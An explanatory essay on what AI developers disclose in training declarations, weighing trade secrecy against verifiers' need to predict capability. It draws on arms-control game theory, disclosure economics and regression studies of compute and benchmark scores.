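# Training Declarations and Trade Secrets: How Much an AI Developer Must Reveal for Its Model's Capability to Be Predicted

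## What a training declaration contains and why developers guard it

A training declaration is a report by an AI developer, or by a state, on how it trained a large AI model. It gives quantities, such as how much computation the training run used and how much text the model processed, and it may also describe choices, such as the mix of data. It is meant to let readers, who usually have no access to the model, estimate what the model can do.

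That reader may be the public, a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state. A regulator may only want to know whether a model has passed the point where legal duties begin. A treaty body or rival government wants to know whether a state has kept a promise, and must allow for the state lying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a declaration for this more suspicious reader. The developer or its government would report in confidence to a "Verifier" on the large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it did with them. The account of use would include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and training code. Baker and colleagues consider the account of ownership less sensitive, because a competitor can do less with it.

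A declaration can be a single page of figures. Even one that short puts the verifier and the developer in conflict, because of how training turns computation into ability.

### From compute to capability

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, while the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer trains the model on rewards for its answers or actions.

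The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: in practice one addition or one multiplication. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, counted the total as follows. Each token costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way forward through the model. Working out the corrections on the way back triples that, which makes six operations. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, training compute is therefore about

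$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute came to about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. (The count leaves out one component, the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.)

Compute is worth declaring because its effect is so regular. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the compute behind it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the big run began, it predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. It also forecast the pass rate on part of a coding test from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, though it found some other capabilities hard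 to predict. The small models used the same methods as the large one, and the forecast depends on that. OpenAI was extrapolating along a single training recipe, its own. (A training recipe is the set of choices that turn compute into capability: data mixture, architecture, training methods and reinforcement learning.)

An outsider who compares developers has to deal with many recipes at once, and needs a second number. The efficiency multiplier says how many times more compute a stated baseline recipe would need to reach the same performance. Training compute times the multiplier gives effective compute, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains as the raw computation a developer would have needed without any algorithmic innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that capability has looked close to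 linear in the logarithm of compute across many orders of magnitude. If the multiplier $m$ acts just like extra compute, then

$$\text{capability} \approx a + b\,\log(m \times C) = a + b\,\log C + b\,\log m$$

Two developers could each declare a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, one using the baseline recipe, with a multiplier $m$ of 1, and the other using better data and methods, with a multiplier of 10. If the form requires only compute, their declarations are identical, but their effective compute is $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ respectively. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope $b$ at roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute. A hidden factor of ten therefore adds about 15 points. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025,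 from its later Claude Opus 4.8. Declaring the compute to five decimal places would not reduce the error, because the error comes entirely from the undeclared $b \log m$ term.

Something like this has happened with real models. The statistical method behind that index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). On the paper's original scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 2.51, even though GPT-5 had used around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. At the pace measured in the paper, that gap is about three months of progress at the frontier.

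The relation is less exact than the formula suggests. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot capture everything a model does. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores implied, and worse on one that involves images. The slope also depends partly on outsiders' guesses about compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call uncertain for models since 2024. The multiplier can also change with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function, $f(C)$, where the better recipe needs only $C/f(C)$ compute to match the baseline's performance at $C$. A recipe that cuts compute tenfold in small runs may cut it by more or less at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a declared multiplier means little without the scale at which the developer measured it.

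Recipes also improve with time, so a compute figure alone becomes a less reliable guide to capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a treaty's monitoring regime therefore has to cover more and more compute to catch the same capability.

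### The fields, one by one

A declaration meant to measure effective compute naturally has seven fields. They differ considerably in how useful they are to a verifier (whoever checks the declaration) and to a competitor.

A verifier can use total compute to place the run on a scaling curve and to check whether it crossed a threshold set in FLOP. Competitors can use the figure to estimate what the run cost, and so how much they must spend to keep up, but they learn nothing from it about how to train a better model.

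A verifier can use the token count to check the compute figure against the formula above, but a competitor can also use it to see how the developer divided its budget between a larger model and more data.

The parameter count is the last input to the same test, and the verifier can also use it to estimate how much hardware it takes to run the model. A competitor could use it to help estimate what the developer pays to serve each customer. Since $C \approx 6ND$, anyone who knows two of compute, tokens and parameters can estimate the third, so a rule that makes developers publish compute and tokens but lets them withhold the parameter count does very little to keep that count secret.

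A verifier can use the architecture, the model's internal design, to check whether that formula applies. Google's T5 uses only half its parameters on each token, so Brown and colleagues counted three operations per parameter per token for it, compared with six for GPT-3. Disclosing the architecture also lets a competitor copy the design without paying for the experiments behind it. Competitors gain much more from learning about new mechanisms than about dimensions. For example, Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's layer sizes largely for computational convenience, citing evidence that performance is not very sensitive to them.

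A verifier can use the data mixture, meaning the kinds of training data and the share of each, to judge where a model is likely to be strong, such as in programming or biology if the developer used a great deal of data from that field. The shares also show competitors which sources the developer found worth repeating. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of its filtered web crawl, because it sampled more often from sources it considered higher in quality.

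The RL budget is the compute and tasks that a developer uses for reinforcement learning. A verifier needs it because pretraining compute alone now understates the capability of many models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A competitor would learn from the budget how far this kind of training keeps improving a model, and on which tasks. Firms have kept most of that information private, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the scaling laws for RL as largely unpublished. So a verifier who received an honest RL budget today would have no good public scaling curve for predicting capability from it.

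The efficiency multiplier would give the verifier the missing term directly. A competitor who sees a declared multiplier of 10 learns that a tenfold saving exists, which is worth knowing, but not how to achieve it. However, the verifier has no reason to believe the figure without checking it. That means either training a model with the baseline recipe for comparison or examining the data, architecture and methods that produced the saving, which are the parts of the declaration the developer least wants to reveal.

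### What developers want to keep private

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of a training recipe fits this definition. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the assets that a model's owner may want to withhold from outside evaluators. These include the weights, architecture, training details, datasets, exact model version, procedure for generating answers and details of the safeguards. Weights cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and governments worry about their theft. Better architectures and training methods let a rival get more out of the same chips. For example, FlashAttention, a published technique for the attention operation, had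 a claimed 7.6-fold speedup. Safeguards are easier to defeat once an attacker knows how they work.

Some datasets are expensive to assemble, especially those that record human judgements, so developers have a commercial reason to guard them. Bucknall and colleagues also mention that secrecy can shield a developer from copyright claims and hide malpractice in data handling. When a developer calls its data mixture a trade secret, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is protecting an investment or avoiding scrutiny.

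Bucknall and colleagues then listed what evaluators need and found the same items: architecture, training details, and datasets. They define a "privacy problem" as any overlap between what evaluators need and what developers want to keep private. They had in mind evaluators who can at least query the model. A verifier working from a declaration can't, so the overlap is a bigger problem.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) defines a developer's secret sauce as its systematic ability to get higher performance from the same compute, through things like better datasets or fine-tuning. The paper expresses this ability as a factor on effective compute, in other words an efficiency multiplier, which reaches the tens for some developers. The information a verifier lacks when it sees only total compute is therefore largely the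 information that gives the developer its commercial advantage.

### From GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI once published nearly all of this. The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report are three years apart.

| Field | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | withheld |
| Token count | 300 billion | withheld |
| Parameter count | 175 billion | withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with widths and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" |
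| Data mixture | five sources with their weights | public and licensed data, no shares |
| RL budget | none; pretraining only | RL from human feedback, no amounts |
| Efficiency multiplier | not stated | not stated |

The empty last row mattered little in 2020. GPT-3 used almost the same architecture as its published predecessor GPT-2, so readers could assume a multiplier close to 1 against a baseline they knew. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI disclosed neither the multiplier nor the training compute. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying how much each one mattered, and said it planned to share further technical details with selected third parties. OpenAI introduced its scaling-law forecast on the same page, so it could predict the model's performance from the facts it withheld.

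Developers have since disclosed even less. OpenAI documents its GPT-5 series across separate system cards (safety and testing reports), launch posts and model pages, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), which concludes that researchers cannot tell whether an improvement comes from better methods, a larger budget, better data or added tools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of that drop reflects new criteria and newly included companies, but part comes from companies withholding information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and then stopped. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business,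 but IBM sells mainly to enterprises and is not competing with OpenAI or Google to build the strongest model.

Even developers who release their weights for anyone to download rarely disclose fully what their training data contained or how much compute the final run used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the pretraining documents of 41 open model releases against 24 criteria. Of the 41, 37 met the criterion on data size, but only three met the one on the data's subject mix and two the one on the final run's compute. The criteria are strict, and some reports that gave partial compute figures earned no credit. Between one release and the next, scores fell 11 times and rose 6 times, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropping from 6 to 3.

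The strongest developers still release numbers about their computing. Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running its own models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. The announcement gave no starting point for this growth, so nobody can convert it into FLOP.

### Ways to declare without publishing

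Publication is the bluntest way to make a declaration, and there are several others.

A size band replaces an exact figure with a range. Because capability follows the logarithm of compute, a verifier loses little precision when the band is narrow. By the slope above, a range spanning a factor of two leaves about 4.5 index points of uncertainty, compared with 15 for a factor of ten. Field-by-field confidentiality sets who may see each field and in what detail. For example, the public might see total compute while only a regulator sees the data mixture.

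Under escrowed disclosure, the developer deposits the full details with a neutral body that uses or releases them only on agreed conditions. Bucknall and colleagues see promise in a neutral intermediary, but warn that developers may have to give up some control and that everyone has to trust the intermediary. Under managed access, which applies to inspections, the inspected party may shield a sensitive item but must then answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

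A sealed program or device could also process the whole record and output only an answer, such as whether a run stayed under a limit. Baker and colleagues built their treaty scheme around checks of this kind, and they say that many of the technologies it needs do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to break them.

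## Theory: when secrecy blocks agreement and when firms disclose

States have long faced this difficulty with weapons, because an inspector who can confirm that a rival is keeping a promise usually learns other things too. Firms face a milder version when they decide what to tell investors. Political scientists and economists have modelled both situations, and their models give fairly definite conditions under which a state would refuse to make a training declaration and a firm would not volunteer one.

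### The transparency-security trade-off

A treaty that limits weapons could often leave both sides better off, since they would keep the same balance of power and spend less on it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such treaties are rare because the inspections needed to verify them can reveal too much. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting, and their government could use that knowledge in a later war or arms race. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access.

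They model this as a game between a state that might arm and a state that watches it. (Similar results hold when both can arm.) In each period the watched state can invest in a secret weapons project, which has some chance of succeeding. It also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which can mean admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information voluntarily, as in a training declaration. Opening up raises the chance that the watcher catches a secret project, but it may also improve the watcher's prospects if the watcher later breaks the deal and starts a war or an arms race.

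A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the watched state must expect to lose by cheating:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n - V_p) - k$$

The left side is the reward for complying, $S$, multiplied by the probability that cheating is discovered, either because the watcher detects the project (probability $\tau$) or because the project succeeds and everyone can see the new weapon (probability $\lambda$). The right side is a secret project's average gain minus its cost, $k$.

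Under the security requirement, the watcher must not do better by exploiting what it has learned:

$$1 + \delta W_A(\tau) + \delta\,[\lambda W_n + (1-\lambda)V_c] - k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the sum of what the watcher could get by breaking the deal and what the watched state could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. The right side is the total value the two states have to share. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

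The transparency requirement sets a minimum for $\tau$, and the security requirement sets a maximum because $W_A$ rises as the watcher sees more. When the minimum lies above the maximum, no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two sides arm.

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful except compliance, a deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect. In their model, distrust prevents arms control only when there are also secrets close to the thing being inspected.

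### A worked example

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the effective compute of any new model, and one of them must declare its training runs to the other. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| $1/(1-\delta)$ | everything there is to share, now and later | 10 |
| $V_c$ | what the watched state gets from an open race | 4.5 |
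| $W_A$ | what the watcher gets from an open race | 4.5, plus any gain $g$ from the declaration |
| $V_p$ | what the watched state gets if caught | 4.5, minus $g$ |
| $W_n$ | what the watched state gets once a secret run succeeds | 9 |
| $\lambda$ | chance per period that a secret run succeeds | 0.2 |
| $k$ | cost of a secret run | 0.2 |
| $S$ | what the deal saves by avoiding the race | 1 |

Putting these into the two inequalities gives

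$$\tau \ge 0.60 + 0.25\,g \qquad \text{and} \qquad g \le 0.32$$

The watcher needs at least a 60% chance per period of catching a secret run, and a little more if the declaration leaks, because a weakened state has more to gain from a secret success. The watcher must also gain no more than 0.32 from what it reads. Here is how four declarations might fare:

| What the state declares | Chance of catching a secret run | Chance needed | Watcher's gain | Result |
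|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 30% | 61% | 0.05 | too little transparency |
| Compute, tokens and parameters | 45% | 63% | 0.15 | too little transparency |
| Those, plus architecture, data mixture and RL budget | 80% | 75% | 0.60 | too little security |
| Full details to a sealed check that outputs only "complies" or "does not" | 80% | 62% | 0.10 | deal possible |

A declaration of compute alone is not informative enough because it leaves out the efficiency multiplier. Adding the recipe makes it informative enough but also too valuable to hand over. This conclusion depends entirely on how fast the gain rises with each declared field, which nobody has measured for states. A false declaration also reveals no violation on its own, so the detection rates assume that the watcher can compare it with other evidence, such as chip inventories or electricity use.

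The steepness of the trade-off depends on what outsiders already know. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that monitoring gives away nothing extra if a rival's intelligence service would have learned the same information anyway. This helps with total compute, since data centres and their power supply are visible from outside, but does little for the data mixture.

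A rival's gain from a declaration can also grow after the state has sent it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A cautious state would therefore judge a declaration by the worst its rival might ever do with it. Daley expects a loop in which the cautious state shares less, so the watcher becomes less certain and asks for more access.

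Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. These races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure indicates how much the cases matter, but it doesn't estimate how much arming the trade-off caused. They chose the cases for variety.

### Where AI training falls

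Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts them by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. When it is low, inspectors have to look harder. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look at one thing also see many others, including trade secrets that their own country's firms could use.

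| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | agreements with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | intrusive inspection of a narrow activity: nuclear material | "dead zone": cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies and found that agreements failed for almost every one in the dead zone. They also place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect states to refuse to show that code because the same technology will be used in so much else. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI rather than how they develop it, but concede that this means responding only after harm has occurred.

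That verdict is an extrapolation. Their data set leaves out technologies that merely enable or enhance weapons, such as electricity, and AI as they describe it is largely a technology of that kind. Their question also changes when an agreement caps every training run, because the verifier then needs to know only whether a run exceeded the cap, not whether the model is military. A cap on raw compute is fairly easy to verify. Daley notes that a large training cluster is an industrial installation that draws power and needs cooling and thousands of scarce chips. A cap on effective compute is much harder to verify, since an efficient training recipe leaves few outward signs. Integration is high in both cases, because the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

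Harack and colleagues are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. They think a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable without giving up too much secrecy. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a check can establish compliance without revealing other information. Vaynman and Volpe assume that verifying AI requires access to its inner workings, whereas Harack and colleagues rely on special hardware and privacy-preserving computation to avoid this. Daley considers it still a conjecture that such separation would hold up against a hostile state.

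### Why a firm would volunteer anything

Coe and Vaynman exclude from their model any facts that would help the state that holds them, because they assume the state would reveal such facts anyway. Economists had already worked out the same idea for firms.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models of a seller who knows the quality of its product, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but not lie. Suppose five AI developers have training recipes that would make them worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to a fully informed investor. Investors know the five values but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, investors value each at the average, 30, so the developers worth 40 and 50 do better by disclosing. Investors then value each of the remaining three at 20, so the developer worth 30 discloses. The valuation of the last two falls to 15, so the developer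 worth 20 discloses. Investors can then infer that the only silent developer is worth 10. Economists call this unravelling.

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost, the harm a firm suffers when rivals use what it discloses. If that cost is 12, the developers worth 50 and 40 still disclose and keep 38 and 28. The developer worth 30 would keep only 18 by disclosing, so it stays silent alongside the two weakest, and investors value all three at 20. Unravelling stops partway, and investors cannot tell a middling developer from a poor one. If the cost is 30, no developer discloses.

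Verrecchia gave every firm the same disclosure cost, so the silent firms in his model are the weaker ones. With training recipes, the cost probably rises with quality, since the best recipe is the one most worth copying. Suppose disclosure costs 45 for the developer worth 50 and nothing for the other four. The developer worth 50 now stays silent whatever the others do. The developers worth 30 and 40 disclose, while those worth 10 and 20 stay silent because investors can't tell them apart from the leader and value each silent developer at about 27. This looks more like the AI industry, where IBM discloses far more than the companies with the strongest models, so an outsider should not read silence as a sign of weakness.

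Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can also fail when outsiders are unsure whether the firm has the information. This applies to the efficiency multiplier, because a developer can plausibly say that it never measured its multiplier against a public baseline.

### Secrecy for advantage and secrecy for safety

In all these models a party hides information to keep an advantage, but some AI researchers want training methods kept secret because the methods would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on this concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI smarter than humans at everything could cause human extinction.

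The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a state would have to declare all the training code, all the training data and the expected compute to a technical body before starting. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, and forbid anyone to publish, teach or fund it. Without that ban, better training methods would soon make the FLOP cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. They expect that after a few years of ordinary progress, even consumer computers would become dangerous.

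Two governments that trusted each other completely would still have a reason to keep a dangerous training method secret, because a third party could use it to train a dangerous model on hardware too small for anyone to notice. If a developer were only protecting its advantage over particular rivals, payment or a reciprocal disclosure could make up for revealing its recipe. Paying the developer would not help with a dangerous method, which has to be kept from everyone who might misuse it.

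Protecting a competitive advantage and preventing misuse are easy to confuse as reasons for secrecy, and a developer has a strong incentive to cite misuse because it sounds nobler. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2023 when it withheld the details of GPT-4. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) studies companies that use algorithms to make decisions about people. It argues that nobody should take claims of trade secrecy at face value, because secrecy can also hide poor or self-serving choices. A rough way to tell an AI developer's motives apart is to ask whom it would show its training recipe to, and when. A developer protecting an advantage should be willing to release a recipe once it is obsolete. A developer that fears misuse should be willing to show a current recipe to a trustworthy competitor, but not to publish an old one that still works.

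### Who reads the declaration, and when

Unravelling depends on an audience that rewards good news. Customers can try an AI model and look up its benchmark scores, so they learn little they need from a training declaration, while a rival learns a lot. That alone would keep most training recipes private. With a regulator the incentive is reversed, because a higher compute figure may bring legal duties. Only small developers then have a reason to disclose, to show that they fall below the threshold for those duties. A regulator could use this by treating silence as an admission of being above the threshold. Cofone and Strandburg propose a related rule, under which suspicious patterns in a system's errors would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure that the company could rebut.

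A neutral reader changes the predictions of both kinds of model. Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party with full access, who reports only whether a state complies, would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, both states have to trust that the third party will report cheating and that the rival's spies have not infiltrated it, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. For firms, a neutral reader brings the proprietary cost close to zero, so even the leader in the example would disclose to it, provided that the reader publishes a verdict. Without a published verdict, investors learn nothing and the firm has no reason to disclose.

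The body that Scher and colleagues propose is not neutral in this sense, because it must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two governments most likely to compete would therefore read each other's code. This is less reckless than it sounds, partly because runs in the declared range could use only techniques from an approved list. The code should therefore contain few secret methods, though the training data could still be valuable.

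Delaying disclosure helps firms. If waiting a year cuts the proprietary cost in the five-developer example from 12 to 4, every developer except the weakest discloses, and investors learn everything. Delay does not make dangerous methods safer to publish, because they stay usable as long as people have chips to run them on. It harms a treaty, because each period without a declaration gives a secret run another chance to succeed. Daley points out that a regime that discovers a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors therefore need the figures before or during a run, when the recipe is most valuable to a rival, but the public can receive them later.

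## Statistical studies: predicting capability when fields are withheld or rounded

Coe and Vaynman's model requires a value for how well a verifier can observe the other side, and the worked example assumed one. Nobody has measured that value for AI treaties, but researchers have measured something similar, namely how well a few facts about training predict the benchmark scores of hundreds of finished models. Their results let us estimate how much accuracy a verifier loses when a developer withholds or rounds a given field.

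### The regression on 809 models

In the largest of these studies, Mertens and colleagues looked for a "secret sauce". They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of downloadable models. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and calculated its training compute as $6ND$. They looked up many of the token counts by hand in model pages and papers. For the largest proprietary models, they had no official figures and used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI.

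They converted scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after correcting for lucky guesses. On this scale a score of 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. They then fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is model $i$'s score and $C_i$ its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and $\nu_j$ on who developed it. Ten major developers have a term each, and the rest fall into three groups by size. Whatever is left over for the individual model is $\varepsilon_i$. Dividing any of the last three terms by $\beta_c$ and raising ten to that power gives an efficiency multiplier.

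The slope $\beta_c$ was 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Models from the last period matched first-period models trained with 7.5 times the compute. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% was specific to individual models and unexplained by any recorded fact. The developer's share ranged from 14% to 34%, depending on which models the analysis included.

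All ten major developers got more from their compute than the small developers who serve as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, DeepSeek's multiplier was 2.3, Microsoft's was 60.5, and Nvidia's was about 61 according to the published coefficients. The widest gap among the ten was about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

The estimates are least precise for the developers that matter most to a treaty. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79. The range is probably this wide because OpenAI's models in the sample are all large, which makes it hard to separate the company's skill from the size of its runs.

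Mertens and colleagues then examined the variation left among the ten major developers' models after removing the effects of compute, period and developer. The model at the 90th percentile still turned compute into score 41 times more efficiently than the model at the 10th. Because developer averages had been removed, this gap is between models from the same company, and a verifier who knew exactly how efficient a company usually is would still face it.

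### Why compute explains the frontier but not one model

The same study attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to their compute. This seems to conflict with a 41-fold gap between models with the same compute.

The two findings are compatible because training compute at the frontier grew so much. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, was trained with $10^{23.9}$ FLOP, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an estimated $10^{27.6}$, an increase of about 5,000 times, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. The efficiency gap between a very inefficient model and a very efficient one is 41-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, and most models lie much closer to the middle. Differences in efficiency between individual models therefore matter little over the whole period, but they matter a great deal when a verifier compares two models trained with similar compute.

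GPT-4.5's score can be predicted from that of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. By the regression's coefficients, GPT-4.5's extra compute adds 2.9 to the log-odds, which predicts a score of about 89%. The later period adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, which raises the prediction to about 95%. GPT-4.5 actually scored 84.6%. After the regression allowed for everything else, it was less efficient than Llama 2 70B by 1.3 in log-odds. The verifier with the most information would have expected GPT-4.5 to get 5% of the questions wrong, but it got 15% wrong. The prediction from compute alone happened to be closer because the terms it left out nearly cancelled.

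A treaty or a regulator deals with one model at a time, so the 41-fold gap is the figure that matters for declarations.

### What rounding costs

Developers may be more willing to report a range than an exact figure, as chemical producers already do for some substances. We can use the 41-fold gap to estimate how much accuracy a verifier would lose as a result. The illustration below assumes that the leftover differences between models follow a normal distribution, that a model is equally likely to fall anywhere within its reported range, and that these two sources of error are independent.

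A factor of 41 is 1.61 decades. In a normal distribution the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.63 decades. A band $w$ decades wide adds a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{12}$. Independent errors combine as squares:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.63^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}}$$

Multiplying the result by the slope of 0.79 converts it into log-odds. The table gives the range one standard deviation on either side of a predicted score of 50%.

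| Compute figure | Error from the band | Total error (decades) | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.63 | 38–62% |
| One-decade band | 0.29 | 0.69 | 37–63% |
| Four-decade band | 1.15 | 1.3 | 26–74% |

Rounding compute to the nearest factor of ten barely increases the verifier's prediction error. Reporting only a band that spans four orders of magnitude roughly doubles it. The European Union's template for public summaries of training data has one such band, for text of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

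The case for rounding is slightly better for large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger. At the lower slope, a tenfold band widens the error by less than 4%, assuming the same residual spread in log-odds.

Rounding can hide whether a model's training compute exceeds a legal threshold. If a law applies above $10^{25}$ FLOP and the reported band runs from $10^{24.5}$ to $10^{25.5}$, the regulator can't tell whether the law applies. Bands should therefore have an edge at each legal threshold.

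Another study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in effect tested rounding on real models. It estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models stay below, for each level of pretraining compute. It fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using six benchmarks. One version ignored compute, one gave each compute bin a single ceiling, and one fitted a smooth curve to the compute figures themselves.

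| Information used | Average miss from the 98% target | Prediction loss on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| No compute | 3.6 points | 0.00623 |
| Compute in bins | 2.8 points | 0.00500 |
| Compute as a figure | 2.2 points | 0.00493 |

The bins captured about 95% of the benefit of compute on the loss measure, which penalises a ceiling more for being too low than too high, and a little over half on the other measure. Zhang and colleagues chose the bin edges so that each bin held a similar number of models. A regulator working in round numbers would not do this, so official bands would probably perform a little worse.

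A ceiling is a useful estimate for a cautious regulator because it already assumes that the developer had a very good recipe, so the multiplier matters less. But ceilings can change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the ceiling was fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks, while on hard mathematics the ceiling kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A regulator who set a compute limit using the early mathematics scores would have badly underestimated what small models could soon do.

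### Declaring the efficiency multiplier

Most of the error comes from differences between recipes, so the efficiency multiplier is the obvious field to ask for. If a developer declares it in a band spanning a factor of about three, and compute in a band spanning a factor of ten, the benefit depends on how much of the remaining variation the declared multiplier captures.

| Share of leftover variance captured | Total error (decades) | Likely score |
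|---|---|---|
| None (no multiplier declared) | 0.69 | 37–63% |
| Half | 0.55 | 39–61% |
| All | 0.32 | 44–56% |

Better information about the multiplier cuts the error by more than half at best, which no improvement in the compute figure could achieve. Almost all the remaining error then comes from the compute band, so more precise compute figures become worth requesting only at that point. Also narrowing the compute band to half a decade would reduce the error to 0.20 decades, or 46 to 54%. A rule-maker should therefore ask for the multiplier before demanding exact compute.

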